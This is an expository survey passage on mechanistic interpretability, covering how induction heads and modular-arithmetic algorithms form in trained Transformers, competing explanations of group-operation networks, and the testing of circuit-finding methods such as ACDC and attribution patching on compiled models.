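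The trained circuit also had more connections than the ideal one. Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy.

### Simpler statistics first

Each example in these tasks has one correct label. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) instead used a task like D'Angelo and colleagues', where the model has to estimate each sequence's own next-token probabilities. Its sequences were Markov chains, in which those probabilities depend only on the current token.

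The best method is close to counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, with a pseudo-count of 1. If token $i$ has appeared $N_i$ times with a successor, $c_{ij}$ of those successors were $j$, and there are $k$ possible tokens, the estimate is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

In the sequence A B A C A B A, with three possible tokens, A is followed by B twice and by C once. Adding one to each count gives next-token estimates of 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. A simpler method that uses only how common each token is gives the highest probability to A, which makes up four of the seven tokens, even though A has never followed A.

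Two-layer attention-only Transformers learned these methods in order of complexity. They began with uniform predictions, soon came close to the token-frequency method, stayed there for a long time, and then switched quickly to counting successors. By the end, their attention patterns matched the two-step induction circuit, and Edelman and colleagues call the result a statistical induction head. One-layer models never switched to counting successors.

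Learning the simpler method seems to have slowed the models down rather than helped them learn to count successors. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where overall token frequencies were no help, the models learned to count successors much faster. This was true even when the models were tested on the original kind of chain.

A simplified model with two trainable parts, one per layer, suggests why. At the start of training, the gradient for the second layer already favours matching identical tokens, but the gradient for the first layer favours the current position rather than the previous one. The first layer receives a useful signal only after the second layer has begun to match correctly. If the second layer is slow to change, the model drifts towards simple token frequencies. The evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in the full Transformers.

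The simplified model also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favor looking back an odd number of tokens, although only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the Transformers shortly before the induction head formed. When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through an additional stage, moving from single-token frequencies to pairs and then to triples.

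### A theory of the order and the timing

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of a similar process. The model's input is $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by a repeat of one of the items. The model stores each layer's output alongside the existing residual stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never overlap.

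Items, labels and positions are vectors with $D$ dimensions, and the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all these weights throughout training, whatever $D$ is. Each block of weights is zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and a fixed matrix that links a label's position to its item's position. The proof uses symmetry. For example, rotating all the items leaves the distribution of training data unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. Only matrices of this form meet that condition.

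In experiments, three of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest, and together they formed an induction head:

- $\alpha$ controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the final item matches the items stored with the labels.
- $\gamma$ controls how strongly the retrieved label affects the output.

Training with only these three numbers gave nearly the same learning curve, with slightly faster learning. The resulting weights look a lot like those of a compiled program, with one scaled matrix for each operation. The architecture contributes to this resemblance, though, because it keeps every variable in a separate subspace, as Tracr does.

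The three operations develop in the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. At first, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns an average of the whole context. The correct label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of this average, which is enough for $\gamma$ to start growing at a rate proportional to $1/N$. Once $\gamma$ is large, better matching reduces the loss. The untrained first layer has already mixed a little of each item into the label after it, but this signal is also weak, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Once both have grown, the gradient for $\alpha$ is strong, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

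The total time until the induction head forms therefore grows as $N^2$, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples this time. This result rests on many simplifications. The result about the 19 numbers assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or positions does not change the data distribution. The model has a single merged QK matrix per head and no OV matrices or MLPs. The timing result also assumes that only the three numbers can change, that training is continuous, that all input vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and that the final item always comes from the last pair.

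The weights appear to take this form even in settings the proof doesn't cover. Muşat and colleagues also found it when they trained the simplified model on random samples. A more standard two-layer attention-only Transformer, with ordinary random starting weights, learned the same three operations with some noise. Their measurements also followed the predicted $N^2$ curve, but the theorem gives no estimate of when induction heads should form in a language model.

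A second theory paper from the group, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extends the approach to other tasks and to models with more heads. It also explains some of Reddy's results. Suppose that a fraction $f_r$ of tokens are too rare to memorise, and that common tokens are followed by something other than their usual partner a fraction $f_v$ of the time. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of about

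$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both fractions are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of its original gradient. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context makes the gradient about $b$ times larger. The theory still assumes perpendicular embeddings and fixed OV matrices. It proves that weights that start in the simple form stay in that form, but the evidence that other weights move towards it is only experimental.

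An induction strategy can also disappear after it forms. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a setting where the in-context strategy develops faster, but training eventually favours another strategy that relies partly on memorised labels. When the final item was identical to an example in the context, the second strategy lost its long-run advantage and the in-context strategy persisted.

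### The training data behind induction heads

A sudden change could mean that a few special texts trigger the circuit. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this idea in four Pythia language models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measurement of the model would change if a training sample $z$ counted slightly more. For a head with weights $\theta$ and a measure $f$ of its behaviour, the influence is

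$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f.$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which they approximated. The formula estimates how training on $z$ would move the head's weights and how much that would change $f$.

Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored every sample in a window of training around the time the heads formed. They then retrained the models with up to 10% of the samples removed or repeated. Removing the most influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

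The influential samples often contained highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML code, or the same few characters repeated. In the 14-million-parameter model, the most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The influential samples were spread evenly over the window, with no cluster just before the change. The models with removed or repeated samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and scores still rose when Chen and colleagues randomly discarded 95% of the samples. Repetitive data therefore affects how quickly the heads form, but they can form without any particular small set of texts.

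In these experiments, in-context learning changed along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues consider this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. The evidence is less direct than an ablation, because repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in other ways.

### Which heads do the work

Even when data and architecture make an induction circuit likely, they may not determine which heads it uses. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, the circuit could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues (2026) varied two of the starting weights in such a model and recorded which circuit formed. Near certain boundaries, small changes in these weights switched the outcome between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others. The boundary between the other two was less sharp, since both use the first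 layer's head in the same way.

Which circuit won depended on the starting weights of the other circuits as well as its own. For instance, a large starting weight that belonged only to the circuit in layers 1 and 2 helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to require a large weight from the circuit in layers 2 and 3, perhaps because this weight suppressed the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which competed with both.

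The heads can also change within a single training run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Two are standard Transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and the third, OLMoE 1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. At up to ten points in training, Xu gave the models random text containing a repeated token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the earlier copy at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

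Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, the earliest point for which OLMoE's weights were available. Of the heads that were induction heads either at these early points or at the end of training, only 29% to 33% were induction heads at both. In OLMo, the set changed because new heads joined it, while in Pythia and OLMoE some early heads also dropped out. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end.

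Ablations showed that an induction head can lose its attention pattern and still help the model predict repeated tokens, though not all do. Three early induction heads in Pythia turned into attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. Removing them when they first formed as induction heads cut accuracy on the repeated-token test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. One of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads instead became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer did.

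Finding the earlier copy is the first step in the alternative circuit, which uses Q-composition, but is not a separate step in the circuit built on a previous-token head. OLMoE may therefore rely partly on the Q-composition algorithm. A search for heads with the standard induction pattern would miss this part of the mechanism.

Xu concludes that the induction capability persists during training while the heads that implement it change. The strength of the capability also changed. Accuracy on the test was only about 4–5% by the end, lower than the 10.2 points that Pythia had lost when Xu removed the early heads. Xu studied only one training run of each model, so the heads that joined or dropped out could differ in another run.

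Training can spread the work of the two compiled heads over several redundant ones, put them in different layers when the starting weights differ slightly, and replace some of them later. The operations are therefore a better guide than the individual heads when comparing a trained model with a compiled program. A search for the program in a trained model has to allow for all of these variations, and a list of the heads involved may be accurate only for the point in training when it was made.

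## Algorithms found in models trained on other tasks

In most of the induction experiments, researchers already knew which algorithm to look for. For other tasks, they have trained a small model first and then worked out how it gets its answers. They have found precise algorithms this way, but often not ones a programmer would write, and sometimes they have found several for the same task.

### Modular addition with sines and cosines

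Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. Each number was a single token with its own learned embedding, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

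To add two numbers modulo 113, a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Tracr could compile the task into a lookup table, with a neuron for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. The trained model had 512 neurons and used trigonometry to compute the answer.

For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding of a number $n$ contains $\cos(wn)$ and $\sin(wn)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention layer and the MLP then add the angles of the two inputs, using the identities

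$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Going past 113 needs no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The scores for each candidate are:

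| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency puts the correct answer ahead by 0.38, and two put it ahead by 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, because the nearest wrong answer is so close to the correct one. The trained model mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these five give a lead of about 2.4.

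Nanda and colleagues checked this account in both the weights and the activations. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Along these directions, the sines and cosines of $w(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The model therefore used these frequencies to do the task, and the rest of the logits was mostly noise.

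### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They tested the model's loss when the logits contained only the five key frequencies, and again when the logits contained everything else. The results divided training into three phases:

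- **Memorisation**, up to pass 1,400. The model learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from 1,400 to 9,400. The model came to rely on the trigonometric circuit for the training pairs, but its loss on unseen pairs stayed high.
- **Cleanup**, from 9,400 to 14,000. The memorised answers faded and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply.

The sudden change in accuracy therefore came after a gradual change in the weights. Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their models didn't grok. With enough training data, the models learned the training pairs and generalised at the same time.

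The same kind of solution appears outside language-model architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that grokked modular addition on pictures of numbers. This model also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

Models trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition but not multiplication. The model turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$, their product is $3^9$. Exponents wrap round at 6, so this equals $3^3$, which is 6. Once the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies matter. A model can seem to lack a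 simple algorithm because researchers have described its activations in the wrong coordinates.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. They found that small changes to a model could lead to a different algorithm, which they call the pizza. They compared a standard one-layer Transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it added the two inputs. Both learned addition modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

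The pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and every such pair has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The model can therefore find the sum from the line, without multiplying the inputs. The region closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

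To treat opposite directions alike, the model has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. With $w$ now equal to $2\pi k/59$, the two algorithms give candidate $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

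The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak signals. The model compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

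The formulas predict measurable differences. A clock model multiplies its inputs, so the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. A pizza model starts by adding them, so changing either embedding has the same effect. The pizza's score for the correct answer should also depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found the following:

| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
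|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing each embedding | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept in the constant-attention model, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ by a single factor, so this gap is strong evidence for the pizza formula.

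Zhong and colleagues then trained models that mixed constant and learned attention. Models switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of learned attention increased, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. A single model could also use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

Many models used neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not fully explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two may therefore depend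 on how detailed the description is.

### Permutations and a revised explanation

Modular addition is a group operation, which is a way of combining two elements of a set that follows certain rules, including that every combination can be undone. Another is applying one of the 120 permutations of five items and then a second. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations and proposed that the networks used a generalised version of the clock.

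Their explanation relies on representations, which assign each group element a matrix so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these can be rotation matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate $c$. It uses the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries as the logit for $c$. This sum is as large as possible when $c$ is correct, because the final matrix is then the identity.

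Chughtai and colleagues' evidence seemed strong. In their main model, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One assigned each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other assigned it 1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The product matrices could be recovered from the hidden activations. Removing the 4 × 4 product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while replacing the relevant activations with exact matrix entries lowered the original loss by 70%. Their models followed the same general scheme across seven groups, but models trained from different random seeds used different representations.

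*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. Before the ReLU, each input permutation contributed one of only a few distinct values to nearly every neuron, and that value identified which of several sets, called cosets, the permutation belonged to. One coset contains all the permutations that move the item in position 5 to position 1.

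A neuron can use these values to test one fact about the answer. Suppose the network has to apply permutation $r$ and then permutation $l$. The result moves an item from position 5 to position 1 if $r$ moves it to some position $j$ and $l$ moves the item at $j$ to position 1. The neuron gets one value from each permutation:

| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from $l$, if it moves $j$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
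| Value from $r$, if it moves 5 to $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The values cancel exactly when the two positions match. If $l$ moves position 2 to position 1 but $r$ moves position 5 to position 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron's activation lowers the score of every answer that moves 5 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects mismatches whose total is negative. Twenty-five tests like this, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

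Stander and colleagues tested the idea on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both sets of values left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one set reduced it to 0%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which detects positive and negative mismatches together, lowered the loss. The representation account did not predict this. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the products of 1 and −1. They also showed mathematically why counting shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with the sums in Chughtai and colleagues' account, so the earlier measurements were compatible with both explanations.

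The coset account was also incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the networks had the properties described in both earlier papers. For the 4 × 4 representation, the weights are built from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which each permutation's matrix rearranges. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 in total. Another 4 × 4 representation needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons, which may explain why networks learned it less often.

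Wu and colleagues tested explanations of a network by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees high accuracy. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks, and they could not derive a useful one from the representation explanation.

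Failing to get a good guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the calculation may give a weaker guarantee than the explanation supports. But many of the networks without a good guarantee did differ from Wu and colleagues' account in ways the researchers could identify. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the effects were in the same direction. The original intervention results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account.

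In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite the dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned. They instead used a small Transformer as a source of mathematical conjectures. Its task was to find which letters could begin a shortest description of a symmetry of a triangular tiling. The model attended mostly to the first few letters of a standard description. Grigsby and colleagues then proved, without relying on their interpretation of the model, that the first six letters always determine the answer.

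### Resolving names in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used causal interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that explains this behaviour. In the main steps, the circuit detects that "John" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads direct attention away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Induction heads help detect the repetition, so a circuit for one behaviour can be part of a circuit for another.

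Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness (whether it includes everything the model uses) and minimality (whether it includes only what is needed). The tests supported the explanation but revealed gaps in it.

A model can solve a simplified version of the indirect object identification task with far fewer parts. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on sequences containing two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model had to give the other name. The data used only six names, and the residual stream had eight dimensions. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads and the same number of parameters reached 100% accuracy.

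In the two-head model, one head attends to the first two names and adds roughly the sum of their embeddings. The other head adds roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. With $C$ for the correct name and $I$ for the incorrect one, the total is

$$(C + I) + (C - I) = 2C.$$

The two heads' roles overlap somewhat, since the second head also computes some of the sum. A two-layer model with one head per layer solved the task differently, with the second head using what the first had computed.

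These results show that the 26-head procedure isn't the only way to find a name that occurs once, but not that GPT-2 small's circuit is needlessly complicated. Adhikari suggests that learning many tasks may make such circuits more complex than necessary, but GPT-2 small also has to handle thousands of names, varied wording and names in different positions. The training data contained all 60 possible sequences in Adhikari's task, so the perfect score isn't evidence of generalisation.

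### What recurs across training runs

If models can solve a task in several ways, a description of one model may mostly reflect accidents of its training. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for what stays the same across models. An algorithmic core is a small subspace of a model's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task. Keeping only the core should preserve performance, and removing it should reduce performance to about chance.

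To find a core, Schiffman looks for directions along which the activations vary and which also affect the output. Let $H$ contain the activations on many inputs, with their average subtracted, and let $J$ contain the gradients of the relevant outputs with respect to those activations. The method uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size:

$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

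The core is the subspace spanned by $H^\top U_r$, where $U_r$ contains the first $r$ columns of $U$. A direction contributes nothing to this product if it has large activations but no effect on the output, or if it could affect the output but never varies.

Schiffman trained three one-layer Transformers from different seeds to predict a Markov chain with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each model had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional residual stream. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, yet a linear transformation could match the activations in one core almost perfectly to those in another. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicted each core's next state from its current one. Its eigenvalues closely matched those of the Markov chain, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every Markov chain has.

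This shows the models kept the same information, but it is weak evidence that they shared an algorithm. If a core only records which of the four states is current, its activations form four points in three dimensions. A linear transformation can match any two such sets of centred points if each set spans all three dimensions. The eigenvalues would also match, because they would come from the sequence of states rather than from how the model calculates its predictions.

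The modular-addition results are more informative about computation. Schiffman trained three two-layer Transformers to add modulo 53. All three grokked, and when they did, compact cores appeared in which adding 1 corresponded to a set of rotations. The method found these rotations without assuming a trigonometric algorithm. Their frequencies differed between seeds, as the representations had in Chughtai and colleagues' models.

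Over the next 20,000 passes through the data, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotations approached 26, the largest number of distinct frequencies possible for this task. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but disabling the model required removing more and more dimensions because the model was storing redundant copies of the same computation. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

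A penalty on large weights can produce extra copies because it depends on the squares of the weights, so spreading the work can reduce the total penalty. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 1 and every rotation contributes equally. A single rotation of strength 1 incurs a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, while four rotations of strength 1/4 incur a total penalty of $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$. This assumes that the copies use separate weights, and overlap between them makes the reduction smaller.

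In Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model, by contrast, the frequencies became more concentrated during cleanup, and only five mattered after 40,000 passes. Weight decay therefore doesn't always make a model use every frequency. The two experiments differed in model depth and modulus, among other things, so they don't show which difference was responsible.

Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. For name resolution, a core at the final token could control the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Schiffman then used two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final token. Keeping a combined 6 to 51 dimensions preserved the behaviour, but bringing performance close to chance required removing 16 to 143. Reversing the activations in either of these larger cores made the models favour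 the wrong name.

A linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the final token also worked across models. After aligning the activations of two models, Schiffman used one model's map to predict how the other's final core would respond to a change at the repeated name. It predicted 60% of the response on average, compared with 77% for the other model's own map. This suggests the models have more in common than a list of their attention heads would indicate. But the map only relates two sets of activations and doesn't specify which heads and neurons produce that relationship, so a core does not yet amount to a program.

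## Circuit-finding methods tested on models whose program is known

Researchers found the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by hand, and no one has a correct answer to check it against, so if an automatic method disagrees with this circuit, either one could be wrong. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured how often GPT-2's answer changed when they replaced one component's output with its value on another sentence. The average was 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for most of the others, but some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. Replacing the output of the first MLP, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, changed 99.9% of answers.

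Compiled models avoid this problem, so researchers have used them, along with trained models with a built-in circuit, to test which circuit-finding methods work.

### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph of heads and MLPs. The user supplies prompts that show a behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works as follows:

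1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start with the full graph $G$ as the candidate circuit $H$, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with the stored corrupted one. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Delete the edge permanently if $D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, and otherwise restore it.
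5. Repeat for every other incoming edge, then move to the next node.

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Because deletions accumulate, the order of the tests can change which circuit ACDC finds. Suppose a neuron helps to compute "$x$ or $y$" as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, both inputs are 1, and the replacement value is 0. If ACDC tests $x$ first, replacing it leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Replacing $y$ as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from $y$. The circuit therefore includes only the input that was tested last. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this failure in a toy Transformer.

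On GPT-2 small, ACDC's results were plausible but hard to check. For indirect object identification, it kept nine heads, all from the previously documented 26-head circuit. It missed the heads that make the correct answer less likely. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to include them, ACDC also kept many undocumented heads, which could be either its errors or heads missing from the original circuit.

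They also ran ACDC on two models compiled with Tracr, one that computes the fraction of "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. The models' circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively. To score ACDC, they varied its threshold and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. A perfect AUC is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

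| Task | Model | AUC with corrupted activations | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | Compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reversing a list | Compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Indirect object identification | Trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Choosing a later year | Trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Completing Python documentation | Trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |

Replacing activations with zeros worked perfectly on the compiled models but worse on all three trained ones, so tuning ACDC on the compiled models would have led to the wrong setting for the trained ones. Zero is a natural "off" value in a compiled model because unused components add exactly nothing. When Conmy and colleagues used corrupted activations instead, they also had to scramble the position embeddings, because otherwise ACDC found none of the components that depend only on position.

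Circuit-finding methods can also be tested on a model that has no circuit to find. In a two-layer attention-only model, ACDC recovered a previous-token head and two induction heads that other researchers had already identified. Conmy and colleagues then shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed its ability to do induction. Two other methods could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the original behaviour, especially when activations were replaced with zeros, so they seem more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

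### Estimating an edge's effect from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once. If an edge carries the activation $e$ on the normal prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, its score is

$$(e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e},$$

where $L$ is the measure of performance. This is the change in $L$ that would result if $L$ were a straight-line function of the activation. The method needs two forward runs and one backward run, whatever the number of edges, and keeps the edges with the largest scores.

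*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared attribution patching with ACDC on three circuits found by hand. Attribution patching scored higher on two of them. This was surprising because its estimates were poor. On the Python documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of actually patching each edge. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept worked better than attribution patching alone.

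The estimate fails completely where the gradient is zero. In the "$x$ or $y$" example, $1 - x - y$ is −1 when both inputs are 1, so the ReLU is flat and both edges get a score of 0. The KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge, because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed and its gradient there is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the normal one:

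$$(e' - e)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial e}.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two inputs, and five steps are enough in practice. In the example, moving $x$ and $y$ together from 0 to 1 in five steps gives gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each edge's score now has magnitude 0.4, so the method finds both edges.

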